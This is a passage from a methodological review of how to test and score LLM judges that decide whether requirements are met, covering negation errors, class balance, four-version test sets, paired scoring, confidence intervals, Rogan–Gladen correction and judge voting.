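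The large shift in verdicts suggests that the models register the word "not". Seo and colleagues suggest that the models don't clearly recognise the difference it makes. They found that the probability of the model's first output word followed similar curves through its layers with and without "not". This is weaker evidence, because a model that answered "yes" to one text and "no" to the other with equal confidence could produce the same two curves.

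### The right judgement and the wrong word

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues give the best evidence that models express their verdicts badly. They asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, recorded just before its verdict, to predict whether the answer was actually correct.

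The classifier worked well on the ordinary question but poorly on the reversed one until Jang and colleagues removed the part of the activity that depended on how the model had to answer. They found that part by giving a model the same material under different instructions and looking for the changes that recurred. The corrected classifier reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 on the reversed question, compared with 0.67 for the models' own verdicts. The models' activity therefore contained much better information about whether an answer was correct than their verdicts did.

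Similar losses appeared without any negation in the question. When the instructions defined "no" as correct and "yes" as incorrect, the models' verdicts scored 0.62 and the corrected classifier scored 0.78. When 0 meant correct and 1 meant incorrect, the verdicts scored 0.77. Much of the difficulty thus seems to come from using "yes" and "no" against their usual meanings.

A classifier can find information that a model never uses, so its success doesn't prove that the model had reached the right judgement. But Jang and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity along the direction their classifier used, and the models' verdicts changed accordingly.

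Jang and colleagues reversed the question but kept the thing being judged the same. Laubrock asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether negated statements were true. Classifiers could determine almost perfectly from every model's internal activity whether a statement was true, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect this. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, corrected those answers. This is encouraging for requirement checkers, which are usually post-trained models, though a requirement about a long design is harder to judge than a short statement.

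### Do requirement checks fail for the same reasons?

Yoon and colleagues found their mechanism in questions with open answers, where a model has to reject "Madrid" and then find another city. Nobody appears to have run their interventions on verdicts of "met" and "unmet", where a judge that rejects one answer has only the other left. A judge could still suppress the original answer too weakly, as those models did, but that is an inference. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of two words is closer to such a verdict, although their models were completing sentences rather than judging.

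If the weak-correction account applies to requirements, models should fail to reverse their verdict most often on requirements they were sure about before the negation. A preference for the word "yes" or "no" should instead cause the most errors on borderline requirements, as it did in Huang's moral dilemmas. A tester could help separate the two causes by comparing errors on the negated requirements with the model's confidence on the original ones.

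A judge that merely repeats its original verdict should repeat "met" as well as "violated". But Bagaria and colleagues' judge answered "violated" to both a requirement and its negation far more often than it answered "met" to both. This looks more like the lean in Seo and colleagues' results, though the judge may have been strict to begin with. Repeating "violated" can also be correct, because carelessly negating "every" or "at least one" can produce a requirement that is unmet along with the original.

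Negations that preserve the meaning are a harder test of the theory. The requirement that the counsellor "does not finish without summarising" contains a "not" but should get the same verdict as its affirmative version. If every "not" pushes a model away from its original answer, some judges will wrongly change their verdict. This could explain some of the inverted verdicts on rubric items, where the judge's stated reason was correct. ALiT trains a model to change its answer whenever a question contains a negative, so the model might handle "has no backup battery" better but "is not without a backup battery" worse. Yoon and colleagues didn't test the trained model on double negatives.

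## How should a test set be built and scored?

The same judge can score 90% on one test and 31% on another when only the share of met requirements differs. A single score also can't distinguish a judge that always answers "yes" from one that ignores the word "not". Controlling the mix of cases and scoring each kind separately reveals both problems.

### How the share of met requirements changes the score

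The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B in the spacecraft test by Darm and colleagues had a confirmation accuracy of 0.97 and a denial accuracy of about 0.24. Suppose both rates stay the same while the share of met requirements, written π, changes. Then

accuracy = 0.97π + 0.24(1 − π)

precision of "met" verdicts = 0.97π / (0.97π + 0.76(1 − π))

| Share of requirements met | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "met" | Precision of "met" verdicts | Precision of "unmet" verdicts |
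|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 47% |
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 56% | 89% |
| 10% | 31% | 10% | 12% | 99% |

When 90% of the requirements are met, a program that prints "met" every time is 90% accurate. The judge does slightly worse, at 89.7% before rounding, even though its accuracy and the precision of its "met" verdicts both look good.

Something similar seems to have happened in *TVR* (2025), where models checked links between automotive requirements, for example whether a system requirement covered a signal named in the stakeholder requirement linked to it. Most models had a precision above 90% on valid links. But Llama 3 70B recognised fewer than 1% of the valid links, so its other published scores, a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 9.4%, presumably describe the invalid ones. These scores imply that only about a tenth of the links were invalid. If so, a judge that called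 links valid at random would also have had a precision of about 90%.

When one class is much larger than the other, accuracy and F1 score can also favor the wrong judge. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained a safety violation. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B had the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and the higher F1 score, but A had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A program that never reported a violation would have been 91.7% accurate, more than either judge.

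With equal numbers of met and unmet requirements, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Balance also makes the estimate of balanced accuracy more precise. If a judge is right half the time on both classes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 50 met and 50 unmet requirements, and about 16 points with 90 met and 10 unmet. Exact balance isn't essential, because confirmation and denial accuracy don't depend on the share of met requirements. Collot and colleagues point out that balance is hard to achieve, since nobody knows the labels before collecting the data, and that discarding labelled items to even up the classes is wasteful.

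They argue for choosing a judge by a single summary number, because when judges are compared on two rates, each may be better on one. If the aim is to rank AI models by how often they misbehave, balanced accuracy is a sensible choice. Choosing by balanced accuracy led to the judge that ranked the models best in 75% of 100,000 simulated scenarios, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges were drawn at random and many were worse than guessing, so the size of the advantage may differ for real judges.

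Anyone who has to act on individual verdicts needs to see both the share of violations a judge catches and the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags. In another example from Collot and colleagues, judge A caught 50 of 200 violations and wrongly flagged 20 of 800 acceptable responses, while judge B caught 40 violations and wrongly flagged nothing. Their balanced accuracies are almost the same (0.61 for A and 0.60 for B), but every violation B reported was real, compared with 71% of A's. A company that automatically blocks flagged responses might reasonably prefer B.

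### The trap in adding "not"

Making unmet requirements by adding "no" or "not" to met ones tests how the judge responds to negatives, which may have little to do with whether it can find a fault. It is an easy way to balance a test set, because engineers often have many met requirements and few unmet ones. But if 50 met requirements are negated to produce 50 unmet ones, every unmet requirement contains a negative and no met requirement does. A judge could then score 100% without reading the design, by denying every requirement that contains a negative and confirming the rest. If it ignored negatives instead, its denial accuracy would be 0, even if it were excellent at noticing that a battery is missing.

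Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this problem in a reasoning test on which BERT, an early language model, had scored 77%, close to the 80% average of untrained people. Each item gave a claim, a reason and two statements, and the model had to pick the statement that connected the reason to the claim. In the 64% of items where only one of the two statements contained "not", that statement was the right answer 61% of the time. BERT reached 71% even when it saw only the two statements.

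Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer swapped, so that "not" no longer predicted either answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) reports a similar problem in FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, where negative phrasing was strongly associated with false claims. One model's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7% on a new test set designed to remove such cues.

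A test author can look for these cues by training a simple classifier to predict the *correct* verdict from the requirement's wording alone. The classifier should score close to 50% on held-out requirements with balanced classes. Bagaria and colleagues used this kind of classifier to predict a judge's verdicts, and found that the criteria the judge marked as violated tended to be longer. Length is therefore another cue to balance between met and unmet requirements.

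### Four versions of each case

A test set should vary the design and the wording of the requirement separately. For each feature, such as a backup battery, the author writes one description with the feature and one without it. The judge then checks each description against an affirmative requirement and against its negation, each time in a separate request. This produces two met and two unmet cases, with one negated requirement in each class.

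The table shows how three faulty judges would score when asked "Is this requirement met?"

| Backup battery | Requirement | Correct verdict | Always answers "yes" | Ignores "no" | Assumes the battery is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | "The station has a backup battery" | met | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| absent | "The station has a backup battery" | unmet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| present | "The station has no backup battery" | unmet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
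| absent | "The station has no backup battery" | met | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Confirmation and denial accuracy expose only the judge that always answers "yes", which scores 1 and 0. The other two judges score 0.5 on both, just like a coin toss. Write a, b, c and d for the accuracies in the four rows, from top to bottom. Three contrasts then separate the faults:

lean towards "yes" = (a + d − b − c) / 2

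loss from negation = (a + b − c − d) / 2

lean towards presence = (a + c − b − d) / 2

Each contrast is 1 for the judge with the matching fault and 0 for the other two. A negative value means the opposite fault, such as always answering "no" or assuming that the feature is absent. All three contrasts are 0 for both a perfect judge and a coin toss, so a report also needs the average accuracy to tell them apart. The four accuracies can be calculated from the average and the three contrasts.

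The first contrast still combines a bias towards a verdict with a bias towards a word. The test set's author can separate the two by repeating the four cases with the question "Is this requirement violated?"

Hasan and colleagues used a similar grid but reversed the question instead of the conclusion being judged. For their data, the first contrast is the word lean calculated earlier. The second is new and measures the accuracy lost on reversed questions. The third is the verdict lean, here towards accepting conclusions.

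| Model | Average of the four cells | Lean towards "yes" | Loss from negation | Lean towards accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | +84 | −1 | +12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% | −2 | +21 | +38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77% | −20 | +41 | +19 |

Qwen3 0.6B and Gemma 3 12B have almost the same average, but Qwen3 0.6B answers "yes" to nearly everything, while Gemma 3 12B mainly accepts too many conclusions. Gemma 4 31B is much more accurate overall, and most of the points it loses are on reversed questions.

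### Shortcuts that the four versions miss

A judge can get all four versions right without understanding them if the descriptions are too uniform. For example, if the station without a backup battery is always described with the words "There is no other battery on board," the judge can answer "met" whenever the description and the requirement both contain a negative or both lack one. To prevent this, some descriptions should express absence without a negative ("The main battery is the only one on board") and some should express presence with one ("The main battery is not the only one on board"). When Niven and Kao trained BERT on negated copies as well as originals, it scored above chance again by using word patterns shared by the claims and the statements.

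A judge that reverses its verdict whenever it sees a negative word would also get all four versions right. The test set can detect this by including negations that keep the requirement's meaning. For example, "The station is not without a backup battery" should get the same verdict as the affirmative requirement, but this judge would reverse it. Comparing the two verdicts also checks consistency without labels.

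Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to negation, so the test also needs two controls: an affirmative paraphrase, such as "A backup battery is on board", and the original request sent a second time. If a judge changes its verdict on 14% of double negatives, 10% of affirmative paraphrases and 3% of repeated requests, most of the 14% probably comes from rewording in general.

The test should also word negatives in more than one way, such as "has no", "lacks" and "does not have". The choice between "incorrect" and "not correct" mattered a lot for Hasan and colleagues' negated questions, though nobody has shown that wording matters as much for negated requirements.

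### Checking that a reversal is a true opposite

The four versions have reliable labels only if the reversed requirement is the exact complement of the original, meaning that every possible design meets exactly one of the two. A reviewer can check this by asking whether any design could meet both requirements or fail both, which many natural-sounding reversals allow.

| Requirement | Faulty reversal | Where it goes wrong | True complement |
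|---|---|---|---|
| At least one sensor has a backup | At least one sensor has no backup | both are met if only some sensors have one | No sensor has a backup |
| The battery lasts at least 10 hours | The battery lasts at most 10 hours | both are met at exactly 10 hours | The battery lasts less than 10 hours |
| The station has a backup battery and a charge monitor | The station has neither | both are unmet if it has only one of them | The station lacks at least one of the two |
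| The alarm sounds before the valve opens | The alarm sounds after the valve opens | both are unmet if the alarm never sounds | The alarm does not sound before the valve opens |

The description must also settle the matter, so silent descriptions belong in a separate group with their own score.

Seo and colleagues show how many machine-written negations can fail. They had GPT-4o add a "not" to each text, then ran the same model three times, at different randomness settings, to check whether the meaning had been reversed and whether the new label was right. They kept a text only if it passed both checks in all three runs. These checks and some balancing of the labels reduced 6,257 texts to 1,950. In the two groups they didn't balance, the checks alone removed 112 of 400 texts (28%). The researchers then read all 1,950 remaining texts and corrected 27 that were nonsensical or factually wrong.

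GPT-4o both wrote and checked the negations, so it may have missed its own mistakes. A different model would be better for the first check. Ideally, two people should then label each item independently, without knowing the intended answer.

### Unmet cases that are hard enough

A test can overstate denial accuracy if its violations are too obvious. The models Liu and colleagues tested denied 2 to 27 points fewer false claims when the violation wasn't in the most prominent part. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* uses the same requirement text for the correct and faulty versions of a program, so differences in requirement wording don't affect the comparison. However, many of its bugs were inserted deliberately and may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

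Past corrections are a good source of realistic cases. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested whether models could find vulnerabilities in code, using pairs of a vulnerable function and the same function after programmers had fixed it. The two versions are nearly identical, so a judge can't succeed by recognising a risky kind of code. An engineering team could build similar pairs from designs that failed a review and the revisions that passed.

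Pairs like these need checking because a recorded fix doesn't prove that the earlier version was faulty or that the later one is sound. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier research that found 20% to 71% of the labels in vulnerability datasets were inaccurate. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and a judge shown only the function can't see those calls. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's own collection of 5,705 pairs, 1,541 had labels verified by running the code, while the rest had labels based on the description of the change or similar clues.

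Difficult cases should still have a clear answer. In 36 of Han and Kim's invented dialogues, the client only hinted that an exception applied, so a literal reading and the intended reading gave different verdicts. Models followed the literal reading in 43% to 92% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Such cases show how a judge interprets hints, but counting one reading as an error would mix differences in interpretation into the accuracy score.

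### Scoring pairs and the weaker direction

A test can give credit only when a judge gets both members of a pair right, which stops a one-sided judge from earning half the points. Cichoń and Dmitruk scored their models this way. The table shows their results on 1,000 pairs, where the requirement is, in effect, that the function has no vulnerability. F1 treats "vulnerable" as the positive class.

| Judge | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong | F1 |
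|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have the same F1, but Grok got both functions right in more than twice as many pairs. A judge that called every function vulnerable would also have an F1 of 0.67. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 was strongly correlated with how often a model called both functions vulnerable (0.86) and barely correlated with how often it got both right (0.16).

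The share of pairs judged correctly also has a weakness, because it can reward random guessing. A coin toss gets 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models in the study, because the models usually give both functions in a pair the same verdict, while a coin gives them different verdicts half the time. Half of those differing verdicts are the wrong way round, so subtracting the share of pairs where both verdicts are wrong removes the coin's advantage. The coin then scores 0, Qwen3-8B 9.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 15.8%, although Qwen got more pairs right than Claude before the subtraction.

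That subtraction gives Youden's J. Denial accuracy is the share of pairs with both verdicts right plus the share with both functions called vulnerable. The false-denial rate is the share with both verdicts wrong plus the share with both functions called vulnerable. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shared term and leaves J, so this net score can be calculated from the two accuracies without pairing. Pairing also shows how often a judge gives both functions the same verdict, which GPT-5.2 did in 87% of pairs.

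Hasan and colleagues instead score a model by the lower of its accuracies on the two answer words. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B scores 0.10, despite an overall accuracy of 54.8%, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scores 0.68.

This minimum is too lenient for the four-version design. The judge that ignores "no" and the judge that treats the battery as present are both right on half the "yes" cases and half the "no" cases, so both score 0.5. In Hasan and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.7 had a minimum of 0.57 even though it was right on only 25% of the cases in its worst cell. Using the lowest of all four accuracies instead gives each of the three faulty judges a score of 0. Another option is to report the share of features on which a judge gets all four versions right, which would be about 6% for random guessing.

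The minimum of several accuracies is biased downwards in a small test, because chance will usually put at least one of them below its true value. With two classes of 20 items each, a coin toss would get an average minimum of about 0.44, although its true accuracy on each class is 0.5. The individual accuracies should therefore be reported beside the minimum.

The scoring rules should also cover missing verdicts. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 reached no verdict in 19.3% of its samples. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, it always reached one. Counting missing verdicts as errors makes the effect of a short limit look like poor judgement, but dropping them may leave only the easier cases in the score.

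### How many items are enough?

For an observed accuracy p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Items per class | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±13 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±8 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±4 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±3 points |

The formula is unreliable for small tests with accuracies near 0 or 1, where its range can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this. Darm and colleagues' unmodified model confirmed about 19 of 20 met requirements and denied 5 of 20 unmet ones, which gives Wilson intervals of 76% to 99% for confirmation accuracy and 11% to 47% for denial accuracy. The intervals don't overlap, so even this small test shows clearly that the model was lenient. A test of this size is too small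 to distinguish two judges whose accuracies differ by ten points.

A perfect score also means little unless the test set is large. A judge that correctly denies all 20 unmet requirements could still have a true denial accuracy as low as 86%. To be 95% confident that it wrongly confirms fewer than 1% of unmet requirements, a tester would need it to deny about 300 of them without an error.

Published margins of error don't always include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items. Darm and colleagues report a recall of 0.95 ± 0.00 for one version, but the margin appears to reflect repeated runs on the same 20 met requirements, and new requirements could produce a different recall. Liu and colleagues give a sampling uncertainty of ±3 points for 200 claims, which is about one standard error. The 95% margin is 4 to 7 points for accuracies between 50% and 90%, so GPT-5.4's drop of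 2 points on hard claims about tables could easily be chance, but Gemini 3.0 Flash's drop of nearly 27 points on charts could not.

Small classes are a problem even in a large test. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses 100 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. The evidence refutes 66 of them, so a judge that always answered "refuted" would score 66%. The two smallest classes have seven and six claims, so an accuracy of 50% on either would have a margin of error of nearly 40 percentage points.

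Related items don't count as independent evidence. If a judge misunderstands what a backup battery is, it may get several versions of that case wrong. Testing 100 features in four versions each produces 400 verdicts, but if errors within a feature have a correlation of 0.5, the overall average may be only as precise as one from 160 independent items. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* handles this by grouping variants of a claim into families and resampling whole families. The tester randomly draws as many families as the original set has, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. Han and Kim did the same with whole dialogues, using 10,000 resamples.

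About 100 features in four versions would be a reasonable start for most purposes. Each cell has a margin of error of at most 10 points, and so does each of the three contrasts if errors in the four cells are independent. Adding the double negative and the affirmative paraphrase for both descriptions brings the total to 800 requests per judge, before repeats.

Some of the features should stay unused until the prompt is final. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* used all 293 claims in its main evaluation during system development too, so its results on them don't estimate performance on new claims. The study has 714 other claims for that. Fixing the analysis in advance also helps. Han and Kim published their hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules 12 minutes before sending the first request, which prevented them from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards.

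The measured rates apply to new work only if it resembles the test cases. If it does, a tester can use the formula at the start to predict the precision of "met" verdicts for any share of met requirements, and correct some results for the judge's known errors.

### A reporting checklist

- Give the number of met and unmet requirements, and say how silent and inapplicable cases were counted.
- Report confirmation accuracy and denial accuracy separately, with a 95% interval for each.
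- Report all four combinations of presence and wording, the three contrasts and the lowest of the four accuracies.
- Give the share of verdicts that changed under a meaning-preserving negation, an affirmative paraphrase and a repeated request.
- Print the exact question, the answer words and their order, and say whether the model reasoned before answering.
- Say who wrote the unmet cases and the reversals, who checked them, and how many they discarded.
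- Count missing verdicts and explain how they affected the score.
- State whether anyone used the test items while developing the prompt or the judge.
- Estimate the precision of "met" verdicts for the share of met requirements expected in real use.

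## Can a known asymmetry be corrected?

A tester who knows how often a judge errs in each direction can correct its overall pass rate, as long as those error rates stay the same. Correcting individual verdicts is much harder. If a judge confirms 855 of 1,000 requirements, the tester may be able to calculate that only about 500 are met, but not which of the 855 confirmations are wrong.

### Correcting the pass rate

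Let θ be the true share of requirements that are met, q₁ the judge's confirmation accuracy and q₀ its denial accuracy. The judge confirms a share q₁ of the met requirements and a share 1 − q₀ of the unmet ones, so its pass rate p is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. Its denominator is Youden's J.

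Take a judge with a confirmation accuracy of 0.96 and a denial accuracy of 0.25, close to those of many judges in the study of programming feedback. If half the requirements are met, then

p = 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.855

θ = (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5

The judge's pass rate is 85.5%, and the correction recovers the true 50%. But dividing by 0.21 multiplies any sampling error in p by about 4.8. With 1,000 requirements, a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points on the pass rate becomes 10.4 points on the corrected figure. This judge's pass rate ranges only from 75%, when no requirements are met, to 96%, when all are, so a small change in p represents a large change in θ.

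The uncorrected pass rate equals the true share of requirements met when θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is about 95% for this judge. A lenient judge can therefore produce an accurate pass rate for a nearly finished design even though it misses three quarters of the faults.

### How many human labels does the correction need?

In practice, the tester has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a sample of requirements that both people and the judge have assessed. The correction treats the human labels as true, so it can't remove errors in them.

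A confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in all three estimates. If the judge assesses n new requirements, and the calibration set has m₁ met and m₀ unmet ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

With 1,000 new requirements and 100 calibration items of each kind, the corrected estimate for the example judge has a 95% margin of error of about 24 points. If people instead labelled 200 of the new requirements, chosen at random, and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points. The correction would need roughly ten times as many human labels to reach the same margin, however many requirements the judge assessed.

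The corrected estimate can be more precise than human labels alone, but only if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues show that when confirmation and denial accuracy are equal and the judge can assess an unlimited number of items, both accuracies must be above about 85%. At 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise when the true share is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, reached this standard, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

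The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. In 100 random splits of the data, 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

Lee and colleagues also suggest how to divide the calibration labels between met and unmet requirements. The tester first labels about ten items of each kind, then uses the judge's errors on them to decide how many more of each to collect. Their rule assumes that both accuracies are close to 1, so it doesn't suit very lenient judges. For the example judge, it would make about 42% of the calibration items unmet requirements. The best share under the variance formula is about 69%, because denial accuracy is the main source of uncertainty.

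### When the error rates change

A difference in the share of met requirements between the calibration set and the new work does not bias the correction, because q₁ and q₀ are each measured within one class. This is the correction's main advantage over subtracting the judge's average overestimate. Suppose 80% of the calibration requirements are met. The example judge marks 91.8% as met, an overestimate of 11.8 points. In the new work, 50% of the requirements are met and the judge marks 85.5% as met, so subtracting 11.8 points gives 73.7%.

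The correction fails if either accuracy changes. If the example judge's denial accuracy is 0.30 on the new work but the tester still uses 0.25, the corrected estimate is 38% instead of 50%. Larger changes are plausible. In the tests on C programs, Mistral Large 3's denial accuracy was 50% overall but only 12.5% on long programs. If half of the long programs were sound and a tester corrected the results using the model's overall accuracies, the corrected estimate of the share that were sound would be about 90%.

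*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them can rank the models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge, Mistral Large, assessed their reasoning without seeing the final answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

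The judge confirmed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the correction treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong. When both models share one calibration set, the correction divides the judge's raw gap by J, so a J of 0.38 made a gap in the wrong direction more than twice as large. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for the corrected gap then ran from −64 to +53 points.

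Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values to help detect this problem, but this check can miss it. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost equal.

An alternative called PPI++ did better in most of Fiedler's comparisons. It starts with the share of met requirements in a human-labelled sample of the new work, and adjusts it according to whether the judge scores the unlabelled work higher or lower than that sample. When J is low, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. It also requires new human labels for each model. For the example judge, adding unlimited judge verdicts to 200 human labels would improve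 precision only about as much as 20 more human labels.

No correction can recover information from a judge that always gives the same verdict, because J is then zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that this applies to the coffee brand's automated gate, which passed all 100 conversations in one batch.

### Estimating the rates of many judges together

Jain and colleagues applied the same equation to all their judges at once. Fourteen models wrote comments on students' programs, and each model then judged all the comments. This gave 196 pass rates, one for each pair of writer and judge. The 42 unknowns were each writer's share of valid comments and each judge's two accuracies. They used regression to find the values that best reproduced the pass rates.

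The pass rates alone can't determine these values, because a high pass rate may come from good comments or a lenient judge. The regression therefore also used human labels for some of the writers, and it penalised errors in denial accuracy most heavily. Without human labels, its largest error in estimating a writer's share of valid comments was 15.8 points. With labels for five of the six annotated writers, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

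Part of that success came from how similar the writers were, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of each writer's comments valid. Predicting that the sixth writer would match the average of the other five, without using any judges, would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression halves that error, which is useful but a smaller improvement than the drop from 15.8 to 1.2 suggests. The regression also assumes that a judge's accuracies are the same for every writer, which was false for the two models in Fiedler's biology test.

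### Voting and vetoes

The regression estimates how many comments are valid but leaves the verdict on each comment unchanged. To change individual verdicts, Jain and colleagues combined the judges' votes. When most judges miss most faults, a majority vote usually misses them too, so they tried a veto rule, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid.

In principle, combining judges can improve discrimination. The table shows what would happen if three judges had the same accuracies as the example judge but made independent errors.

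| Rule | Confirmation accuracy | Denial accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Majority of three | 0.995 | 0.16 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Any one of three can veto | 0.88 | 0.58 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Both rules raise d′, and the number of votes needed for rejection determines the threshold.

The real judges gained much less. The four-vote veto had a confirmation accuracy of 95.5% and a denial accuracy of 30.9%, which gives a d′ of about 1.2, hardly better than one typical judge's. The judges made many of the same mistakes. If 14 judges with a denial accuracy of 25% made independent errors, all 14 would approve about 2% of invalid comments, but all 14 actually approved 26%.

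The veto nevertheless estimated the overall share of valid comments well, to within 2.8 points for each of the six annotated writers, because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Based on the published rates, it wrongly rejected about 250 valid comments and wrongly accepted about 310 invalid ones. Only around a third of the comments it rejected were invalid, so a teacher who deleted them all would mostly delete good advice. The cancellation also depends on nearly all the comments being valid. If only half were valid, the veto would estimate that about 82% were.

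Majority voting's largest error was 14.8 points, but much of this came from missing data. About 9.7% of the judgements were missing or unusable, and a comment needed eight approvals to pass, so each missing judgement counted against the comment. After repairs reduced that share to 3.5%, the error fell to 4.8 points. The veto was less affected because it counted only explicit rejections. However, Jain and colleagues chose the four-vote threshold using the same six writers, so it may do worse on new writers.

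Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two replies several times. On one dataset, the correlation between errors in repeated answers was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes, and at 0.7 about as much as 1.3.

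The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is little evidence of correlation, because five independent votes from a judge that is usually wrong would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The stronger evidence is that a formula assuming independent votes missed the observed accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 points on two datasets, while one that included the correlation missed by less than one point. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

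### Asking for proof and disproof separately

Another approach is to let the judge withhold a verdict. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, asked models separately whether a proposed answer could be verified and whether it could be refuted. If a judge is asked both questions about a requirement, there are four possible combinations of responses.

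| Can the judge verify it? | Can the judge refute it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | met |
| no | yes | unmet |
| yes | yes | no verdict, because the responses conflict |
| no | no | no verdict, because neither case is established |

Six models judged 400 answers to science questions from GPQA and 400 to general-knowledge questions from SimpleQA. Half the answers in each set were correct. Each model answered each question three times, and the majority response counted. The table compares this method with simply asking whether the answer was true or false. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers, and coverage is the share of cases that received a verdict.

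| Dataset and models | Macro F1, one question | Macro F1, two questions | Coverage, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.63 | 0.70 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.56 | 0.61 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.66 | 0.74 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.57 | 0.62 | 50% |

The higher scores don't show that the models became better at telling true answers from false ones, because the scores exclude cases without a verdict. Suppose macro F1 is roughly equal to accuracy. On 100 GPQA items, the larger models would get about 41 right and 18 wrong, and leave 41 undecided. With one question per item, they would get about 63 right and 37 wrong. Tossing a coin for the 41 undecided items would bring the two-question total to about 62 right, which is no better than using one question. The same is true of the other three rows.

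The method seems to identify the cases where the model's verdict is unreliable, which is useful if a person can review them. But it used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

The method protects against some biases but not others. A judge that answers yes to every question will answer yes both when asked if it can verify a requirement and when asked if it can refute it, so the result is an abstention instead of a false confirmation. But a judge that accepts weak evidence will answer yes to verifying an unmet requirement and no to refuting it, so the result is still a false confirmation.

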